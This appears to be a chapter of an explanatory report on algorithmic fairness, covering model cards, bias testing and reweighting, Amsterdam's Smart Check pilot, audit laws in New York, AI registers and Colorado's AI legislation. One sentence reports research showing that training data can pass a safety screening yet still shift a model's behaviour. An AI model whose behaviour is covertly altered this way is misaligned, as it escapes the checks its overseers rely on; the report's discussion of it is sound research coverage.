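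Some documentation is written years too late, by outsiders who can only collect what others have already recorded. In late 2022, Liang and colleagues added model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote them all, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads rose moderately, so users seem to have valued the cards. The datasheets that *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides for three widely used datasets, including the COMPAS records, also depend on what was recorded earlier. A later researcher cannot tell from the files how a clerk chose them in 1990 if nobody wrote it down at the time.

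Language models can now write the cards, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), and *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a benchmark for comparing their results. This will probably fill many blank sections. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation because they saw the main benefit of a datasheet as making its creators stop and think. Automation also has a practical limit, because a program can count the applicants in the hiring record but can't report that the managers could see their names unless somebody supplies that information.

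Datasets can also stay in use after they are withdrawn. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of millions of photographs of faces, but copies and derived datasets stayed in use. Reviewing the research in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) report that this is common because no standard way exists to mark a dataset as withdrawn and tell its users. They also cite evidence that companies change models already in use without updating the documents. An employer should therefore check that the card describes the version it is running.

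The sections on harm stay blank for more ordinary reasons. Das and colleagues mention weak incentives, a lack of resources and documentation that does not fit how teams work. In an interview study cited in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, developers were selective about which ethical issues they wrote down. They may have had good reason, since Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet can expose its creators to legal risk.

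### Proving what the developer knew, and when

That legal risk also makes a datasheet useful for judging responsibility. Blame depends partly on what the developer could have known, which outsiders can rarely prove. Suppose the personnel department gave the developer a datasheet on 3 March stating that the labels were managers' unreviewed decisions, and the developer began training in June. The developer then had three months' notice and cannot call the result unforeseeable. If the department never supplied that information, more of the blame falls on the employer, though the developer should still have asked.

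A date on documentation is of little use if someone can change the text without leaving a record. Suppose a vendor discovers in September that its model penalises a certain CV template and adds a warning to the model card. If the new card replaces the old one, nobody can show what the vendor had told its customers in June. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each card, and an employer can get much the same protection by saving a copy on the day it signs the contract. For similar reasons, Das and colleagues recommend dated versions of government lists of AI systems.

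A developer who documents a model's limitations frankly can end up worse off than one who leaves the section blank, because the disclosures are evidence against the developer. A buyer can correct this by requiring developers to answer every question and accepting "we did not check" as an answer. A developer who gives that answer about differences between groups admits to choosing not to look despite knowing that the question mattered, which is harder to excuse than ignorance.

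## Choosing, checking and correcting the training data

A datasheet can show an employer that its hiring record is unfit for training a model, but the employer still has to decide what to use instead. It has to choose an outcome to predict, people to sample and traits to record, and then correct the data where it can. These choices affect people who had no part in making them, so it also matters who has a say in them.

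### The outcome and the sample

The label deserves attention before any statistical correction, since Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group just by predicting illness instead of cost. One check is to list the people whom the label would misclassify, given the purpose of the decision. For "hired", these are the good applicants whom managers rejected. In Amsterdam, the label "investigation worthy" did not single out fraud, because an investigation could also end in a rejection, a smaller benefit or a request to correct the paperwork.

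An organisation can also consider predicting something else. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart asks why Amsterdam doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Mistakes would do much less harm, because a person wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

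The next choice is whom to sample. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, which left out everyone whom caseworkers had let through without investigation. A random sample of applications would have been representative, but many applicants would have been investigated needlessly. If 7 per cent of applications merited investigation, the city would have to investigate about 14,000 people at random to find 1,000 such cases, and about 13,000 of those investigations would be unnecessary.

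A smaller random sample could still have helped to check the model. With 500 applications, the city could have estimated the true share at roughly 5 to 9 per cent, which is precise enough to have helped it set a better cut-off before the pilot.

Inspecting the training files also has limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screening and still change how a model behaves.

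### Why deleting the group column fails

Many organisations don't record ethnicity, hoping to avoid bias, but the remaining columns can still reveal it, sometimes only in combination. In *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) describe a Dutch education agency whose system used age, education and distance, which together could act as a proxy for a student's ethnicity.

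Suppose an agency has files on 400 students, half of them from an ethnic minority.

| | Lives near parents | Lives far from parents |
|---|---|---|
| Younger students | 80 of 100 from the minority | 20 of 100 from the minority |
| Older students | 20 of 100 from the minority | 80 of 100 from the minority |

Half of the younger students belong to the minority, as do half of the older students, half of those who live near their parents and half of those who live far away. Checking the age and distance columns separately will therefore reveal no proxy for minority membership, but a model that uses both can identify the group correctly for 80 per cent of students.

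Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest testing for this by trying to predict ethnicity from combinations of the other columns. To do that, the tester has to know the ethnicity of at least some of the students. Deleting the ethnicity column therefore removes data the tester needs, even though much of the same information is still available to the model through the other columns.

### The case for and against collecting sensitive data

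With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and some other traits. Sex and age are not on that list, which is one reason European organisations find it easier to test for bias against women than against ethnic minorities.

IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* sets out both sides of the dispute over adding an exception that lets organisations use sensitive personal data to test for bias. Organisations struggle to detect discrimination without an exception, but the data they store under one could leak or they could misuse it, and they may still fail to build a fair system. Slides from CNIL (2023), the French data protection authority, add that people may change their behaviour if they know that somebody is recording their sensitive traits.

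The slides also cover three substitutes, each with a drawback. Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real files, become less useful as their privacy protection improves. Asking applicants to volunteer their ethnicity avoids guesswork, but those who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. An organisation can instead infer ethnicity from names or postcodes, but errors make the groups look more alike than they are.

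Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of another of equal size. The impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. If a program assigns one person in five to the wrong group, and is equally likely to do so whether or not the tool selected them, the measured rates become 47.6 and 40.4 per cent. The ratio rises to 0.85, and the tool passes. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* argues that researchers have done too little work on the more private ways of testing, and that sensitive data remain essential for now.

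### What EU law requires and permits

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act governs the data behind high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must examine their design choices, the origin, original purpose and labelling of the data, and what the data are supposed to measure. They must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing. They must take appropriate measures against any biases they find. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text.

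The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The invented hiring record could seem representative and accurate, so the duty to examine what the data measure is more likely to reveal the problem with its label.

Developers may need sensitive data to look for bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examined the Act's original exception, Article 10(5), which covered only developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) replaced it with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The new article also covers deployers and the developers of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct serious biases of the kinds listed in Article 10, and they must meet six conditions.

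| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for an employer testing for ethnic bias |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | It has to rule out the substitutes first |
| Technical limits on re-use, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | It should replace names with codes and keep the data out of other projects |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality may see the data |
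| No other party receives or can access the data | On a plain reading, it cannot send them to the vendor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A later test may require new data |
| Written reasons why the use was strictly necessary | It has to explain why other data were not enough |

The ban on sharing is a problem for an employer that buys its system, because the employer has the applicants' data and the vendor has the model. They may be able to get around this by doing what journalists did in Amsterdam, who sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This method requires trust in whoever runs the tests, and according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

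In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the draft's wider exception in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, because undetected bias can harm more people than the testing does. The draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and they asked for the stricter wording back. They also wanted the law to limit the exception to serious risks and give examples outside the high-risk category. The final text restores "strictly necessary", and the European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

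European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other campaign groups criticise the exception in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), arguing that it will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They consider replacing names with codes weak protection, since AI tools can often work out who the people are. They also point out that systems outside the high-risk category escape most of the Act's other duties, which makes misuse harder to detect. This last worry is reasonable, although data protection authorities can still investigate under the GDPR. There is also a risk of too little testing. For everyone except developers of high-risk systems, Article 4a permits bias testing without requiring it, so an employer that would rather not know whether its system is biased can choose not to test it.

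The same regulation postponed the duties in Article 10. For hiring systems and most other high-risk uses, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of these reasons might be objective but worried about people's rights in the meantime.

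A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. EDRi says this rewards vendors for launching before the deadline. Under the text, a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could indeed avoid Article 10 for as long as its design stays much the same. Article 4a already applies, so developers can lawfully test for bias before they are required to.

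### Reweighting the hiring record

Suppose the employer now has the group data but no better label than the managers' decisions. It can keep every file and change how much each one counts in training. This correction, called reweighting, gives each combination of group g and outcome y the weight

w(g, y) = (number in g × number with y)/(all files × number in g with y)

The weight is the number of files we would expect if hiring were unrelated to group, divided by the actual number. In the invented record, the managers hired 480 of 2,000 applicants, so we would expect 240 hires from each group.

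| | Actual files | Expected files | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, group A | 320 | 240 | 0.75 |
| Hired, group B | 160 | 240 | 1.5 |
| Rejected, group A | 680 | 760 | 1.12 |
| Rejected, group B | 840 | 760 | 0.90 |

With the weights, the 320 qualified applicants hired from A count as 240 and the 80 rejected count as about 89, so the model scores qualified applicants from A at 240/329, or about 0.73. The 160 hired from B also count as 240 and the 240 rejected count as about 217, so the score for qualified applicants from B is 240/457, or about 0.53. Without the weights, the scores were 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B.

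Every qualified applicant from both groups now passes at a cut-off of 0.5, but everyone from B fails again at 0.6. If the employer instead fills 480 places from the top of the list, it takes 400 people from A and 80 from B, as it would have without the correction.

A gap remains because the weights equalise the hiring rates of all applicants, including the unqualified ones. If the employer calculated the weights among qualified applicants only, they would be 0.75 and 1.5 for those hired and 2 and 0.67 for those rejected, and both groups would score 0.6. But that requires a trustworthy record of who was qualified, which the employer could use as the label instead. Reweighting also assumes that the groups should have equal hiring rates, which is right in this example only because both have 400 qualified applicants.

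The employer needs each past applicant's group to calculate the weights, but not to score a new applicant. An employer that deletes the group column therefore cannot test whether this correction is needed or make it.

### How Amsterdam corrected its model

Amsterdam used the same technique on Smart Check. Its officials had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authorities' use of an algorithm in the childcare benefits system had contributed to a scandal in which nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

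Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019. The city used a readable model that left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and planned instructions and training to keep staff from relying too much on the score. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model.

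It then had to decide what would count as bias. For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports give these figures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

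The model disadvantages non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

That is a humane reason, but the measure can miss part of the burden. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones did not merit investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, the city would have met its standard. But the model would have flagged 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch ones.

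In 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men. The caseworkers' errors, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

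The team reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications that merited investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among the remaining applications. Afterwards, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

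Other gaps widened, including the one between parents and people without children, which the city had not examined. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong. De Zwart warned that the model might still treat women with a migration background unfairly, even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly.

### What the live pilot showed

From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

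A higher cut-off could have corrected the rise in investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found no clear explanation for the reversed bias. Chance may account for some of it. Suppose the applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women, which is 22 per cent more. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in twelve with a model that was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial.

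The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" state that the model did not discriminate, and he wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said that continuing with such a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

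Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. His objection is a good reason to correct the caseworkers' bias but a weak reason to keep the model, which sent more people to investigators without choosing them noticeably better.

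The city's test measured bias in the old applications accurately but did not reliably predict bias in the new ones. An organisation that corrects its data therefore has to keep measuring after launch, which is hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 4a to delete sensitive data once the bias has been corrected. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the statement that it treats most groups more equally than staff do.

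Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it is almost impossible to rule out discrimination by an algorithm, partly because we can establish it only after it has happened. Weerts would rather address the deeper causes of discrimination, and suggests that preventing fraud may be better than detecting it.

### Who has a say

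Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, opposed Smart Check well before the pilot. City staff first presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021. Over three meetings, its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued with the project, and the elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, after years of work.

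In *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, a study of Amsterdam, Fontes and Jansen (2025) argue that public participation lets people deliberate about the values and trade-offs in such systems. For example, no calculation can settle whether a fairness measure should require needless investigations to fall equally on all applicants or on all innocent ones. The people affected may also question the project itself. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, but wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and its distrust of people on welfare.

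De Koning doubts that the council would ever have approved Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. Even if that is true, people who face home visits have reason to feel strongly. Others fear that consultation lends respectability to decisions already made. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). Amsterdam's consultation did change the model, but the council could influence only how the city built it. An organisation should tell participants at the start whether they can stop a project or only amend it.

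The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues more broadly for collective control in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Most privacy law concerns the relation between a person and whoever collects their data. Viljoen argues that data are valuable mainly because they reveal something about other people who share the same traits. For example, one man's tattoo might help the police classify a stranger with a similar tattoo as a gang member, and the first man's consent would not protect the stranger. Similarly, the 3,400 files used to train Smart Check affected new applicants who did not appear in them, and the consent of the people in the files could not have protected those applicants. Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate, weighing the interests of everyone affected.

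This explains well why individual consent is not enough, but it is harder to say who should decide instead. A majority could vote for a system whose mistakes fall on a minority, so people would still need individual rights against it. Collective bodies also take time and money to run, and the organisations they are supposed to control may come to dominate them.

Collecting ethnicity data for bias tests calls for collective decisions, which are difficult to make. An applicant who declines to state her ethnicity protects her privacy but makes it harder to detect bias against others in her group. Applicants might accept the questions if they could decide together who holds the answers and when the answers are deleted. A trade union can negotiate such terms for employees, but job applicants rarely know one another and usually have nobody to negotiate for them.

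## What public disclosure and audits achieve

Lawmakers and campaigners often ask organisations to publish information about their systems, because people cannot object to bias they have no way to detect. Publication is supposed to produce accountability in four steps. The organisation releases the information, a person or body understands it well enough to notice a problem, that party has the standing to demand an answer, and a poor answer has consequences.

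Publishing a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women achieves little if nobody reads them, if the only readers are applicants whom the employer can ignore, or if the regulator cannot impose a fine.

### Objections at each step

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) starts by presuming that the data, the model and its use should all be public, then gives three reasons against releasing everything. Published training data could leak personal details to companies that trade in them. Companies regard their models as property, and public bodies often buy software from them. People could also game a model once they knew its inputs.

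Gaming matters when people can improve their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. A hotel that learns that guests rate cleanliness will clean its rooms, which is what everyone wants. But a lender's inputs only predict repayment, so borrowers who learn that credit card use counts against them can give up their cards without becoming more likely to repay. Still, evasion usually involves some sacrifice, and nobody can change their place of birth.

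De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies bound to secrecy should see everything, while affected people should get an explanation of the decision made about them. This works only if the oversight bodies use their access. The objections to publishing code or data apply much less to publishing results, because selection rates for large groups do not reveal anyone's personal data, show applicants what to imitate, or let a competitor rebuild the model.

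In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that publishing information about a system leads people to understand it. An organisation can publish so much that the important part is hard to find, and the system may have changed by the time anyone has studied it. They also object to leaving individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what matters. If people learn of wrongdoing and it continues anyway, they may only become more cynical.

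Johnson's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* calls accountability a social practice because it works smoothly only when both the organisation and those questioning it already expect an explanation. After a bridge collapses, investigators know whom to question and which standards apply. For algorithms, people have not yet agreed who must answer to whom, by what standard and with what penalty, and publishing the code does not settle these questions.

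But the same account supports continuing to ask, because when a company responds to a demand it could have ignored, even evasively, it strengthens the expectation that it owes an answer.

### Outside tests that led to changes

Transparency has some clear successes. The companies named in *Gender Shades* quickly improved their systems, while the system from Amazon, which the paper had not covered, still made many errors. The companies may have differed in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that being named made a difference, but it suggests that it did.

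ProPublica's tests of Facebook had a slower effect. In 2016 its reporters bought a housing advertisement that excluded people whom Facebook had classed as having an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "affinity", and Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. Facebook promised to improve its checks. A year later the reporters tried again with dozens of rental advertisements that excluded various groups, and Facebook approved them all. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode only in 2019, when it settled lawsuits by civil rights groups and others. It took legal pressure to produce a lasting change, but the lawsuits were possible only because the practice had been discovered.

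None of these testers needed the company's code. They did need a service that outsiders could use, which a rejected job applicant rarely has.

### Who audits, and who pays

An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated standard. Amsterdam's Smart Check went through three kinds.

| Kind of audit | Who does it and who pays | Usual access | Example from Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
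| Internal | The organisation's own staff, from its own budget | Potentially everything, including applicants' files | The city's tests for bias before and during the pilot |
| Commissioned | An outside firm that the organisation chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Deloitte's review, for €35,000 |
| Independent | Journalists, academics or regulators, paid by someone else | Often only inputs and outputs, unless the owner or the law grants more | Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the code, with tests that the city ran |

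The internal tests had the most effect in this case, because they led the city to end the pilot, whereas Deloitte had approved the project. But an organisation can keep the results of an internal audit to itself, and outsiders then have only its word that the audit took place.

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. To test whether changing the name on an invented application changes the result, an auditor only needs to be able to submit applications and see the results. Comparing selection rates between groups requires real applicants' results and group membership, and checking the training labels requires the training records. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need a model's weights and documentation, because testing inputs and outputs can miss problems and seldom reveals their cause.

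Whoever commissions an audit also chooses what it examines. The hiring company pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to check its screening software, and they reported in 2021 that the software met the four-fifths rule, as the company claimed. They did not examine whether the games used to assess candidates predicted job performance.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when 59 per cent did. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors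 were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited polluted less. The experiment cannot show how much the payment alone contributed, and smokestack emissions are easier to measure than bias. But the conflict of interest is the same when an employer picks the firm that audits its hiring tool.

### New York City's audit law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor cannot have helped to build the tool or hold a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The law does not set a minimum ratio that tools must meet.

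In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 35 and references 25. It stops applying if the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, as long as the score can't overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see the weights. Wright and colleagues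 call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean either that the employer is breaking the law or that it has no duty to publish.

This discretion may also help explain why nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of those 30 then conclude that the law doesn't cover them, the public sees 80 reports, and only one in eight has a low ratio. The published audits would then make hiring tools look much fairer than they are.

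The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected 75 per cent of test calls made by the Comptroller's staff. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

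Complaints are a particularly poor way to trigger enforcement of this law. An applicant who gets no notice has no reason to think that an algorithm was involved, so the worst offenders are the least likely to attract a complaint. The law's fines of up to $1,500 per violation can add up only if someone investigates, even though each day counts as a separate violation.

### What government registers leave out

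Governments also publish lists of their own systems. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations, and a reader cannot tell whether the rest use no AI or did not report it. Almost a quarter of the entries (24.4 per cent) did not specify their data.

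The register classes 86 per cent of the systems as internal, but a tool that only officials operate can still affect the public. One border agency system uses 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The entries commonly describe what the technology does and how much time it saves, but rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise its mistakes. Many do not mention uncertainty. The researchers call the result "visibility without contestability". They studied only the text of the register, so training and safeguards may be better than the entries describe, but a citizen who wants to challenge a decision has only the same text.

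The United States has published several releases of its federal inventory, so researchers can track individual systems over time. Das and colleagues compared three releases, in which the number of entries grew from 710 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Most systems had no permanent identifier, so the researchers used software to match names and descriptions and checked the doubtful pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses of AI that appeared in both 2024 and 2025.

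Agencies had classed 272 of these as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024. A year later, 228 were in the new "high-impact" category. The other 44 were not, so agencies did not have to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Agencies had to justify the change in writing for 16 of the 44, but not for the 28 they had moved directly to "not high-impact", and 18 of those 28 entries gave no reason. Some of the changes may have been right, but people outside the agencies cannot tell when no reason is given.

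Written justifications did not always help. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries that required a justification, and that sentence only restated the official definition. Two of its offices also disagreed on whether to class PATTERN, a tool that predicts reoffending, as high-impact.

Even the entries for systems that stayed in the top category were often incomplete. The question about potential impacts was left blank in 44.9 per cent of the deployed high-impact entries, and nearly all of those blank answers came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Only 18.1 per cent of the deployed high-impact entries reported established training for operators. The entry for a résumé-screening tool already in use at the Department of Homeland Security stated that potential impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".

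Some information also disappeared between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the data behind the Care Assessment Needs score, including race or ethnicity, sex and age, but in 2025 it left those answers blank. The 2025 questionnaire also dropped the question of whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

These findings also modestly support registers. The researchers could identify the 44 reclassified uses only because the government had published both releases and left the older one online. But the inventories lack a body that reads them and can demand explanations from agencies. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, has reviewed 20 inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15, according to research that Das and colleagues cite, but agencies were still leaving required answers blank in 2025.

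### Colorado's duty of care, and what replaced it

Colorado's legislature originally decided that organisations should have to prevent discrimination as well as disclose their systems. The law it passed in 2024, *Senate Bill 24-205*, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so an organisation could not have excused itself by showing that it meant no harm. The law would have presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it assessed and reviewed its systems and met the act's other requirements, unless someone proved otherwise.

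The duty never applied to anyone. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil rights, reports that xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that parts of the act violated free speech and equal protection, and that the US Justice Department moved to join the case. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act. The House had passed the bill by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

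| | 2024 act, repealed before it took effect | 2026 act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty, though other discrimination law still applies |
| Looking for bias | Impact assessment and annual review, as evidence of reasonable care | Not required |
| Informing the state | Report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Not required |
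| Informing the public | Statement on the systems in use and how the deployer manages their risks | Notice that the deployer uses such a system |
| After an adverse decision | Correction of data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible | Description of the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), also requires developers to give deployers a description, similar to a model card, of the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Developers and deployers must both keep records of their compliance for at least three years. They may withhold trade secrets but must disclose that they have withheld something.

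Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, defends the change in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), calling the first law "pretty aggressive" and saying that the aim was never to hurt AI. The new law is broader in some respects. According to *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, it no longer exempts banks, and it covers systems whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision, whereas the old law required a "substantial" factor.

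EPIC objects that the law no longer includes the duty of care, the impact assessments or the reports to the attorney general, and that some exemptions remain. Both sides are partly right about the exemptions. Banks are now covered, but the law treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate state insurance law, and it leaves most decisions by health-care organisations outside its main duties.

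The larger loss is that the new law doesn't require anyone to look for a pattern of discrimination. Senate President James Coleman, another sponsor, said at the signing that he had once applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing, then applied for the same job two weeks later as James and got it. Under the new law, the notice to Rashad would describe the decision and the system's role in it, but not what happened to James or how often the system rejected people with names like Rashad. An applicant could follow every instruction in the notice and still not discover the discrimination.

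Goodwin expects companies to test their systems anyway. If someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, developer and deployer share liability according to their fault, and a contract generally cannot shift one party's liability to the other. Both therefore have a reason to gather evidence that they took care. Goodwin's expectation is plausible for large companies that expect lawsuits, but less so where applicants have no evidence of a difference between groups, because the threat of a lawsuit is then weak and a company's own test could supply the evidence against it.

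Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct a violation before any enforcement action, if the attorney general thinks a correction is possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the work and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

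Much will depend on the detailed rules, which the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. An October draft addresses the problem that weakened New York's law. It presumes that a system's output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, unless the deployer shows otherwise. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a trained reviewer may agree with a system for independent reasons. That is true, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with its records of an independent review, which the applicant lacks. California's rule, which also takes effect on 1 January, is closer to New York's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that it covers a system only if the business makes the decision without human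 involvement, so a qualified reviewer with real authority takes the system out of scope.

The Chamber also opposes giving people their own scores, because someone could use them to reconstruct the model. This could happen with a simple model. If a score is a weighted sum of 15 facts plus a constant, 16 applicants with sufficiently different files could pool their facts and scores and calculate every weight. A complicated model would take far more people. But sharing scores is also the most useful disclosure for detecting bias, because a group that pooled them could find out whether the model penalised a postcode.

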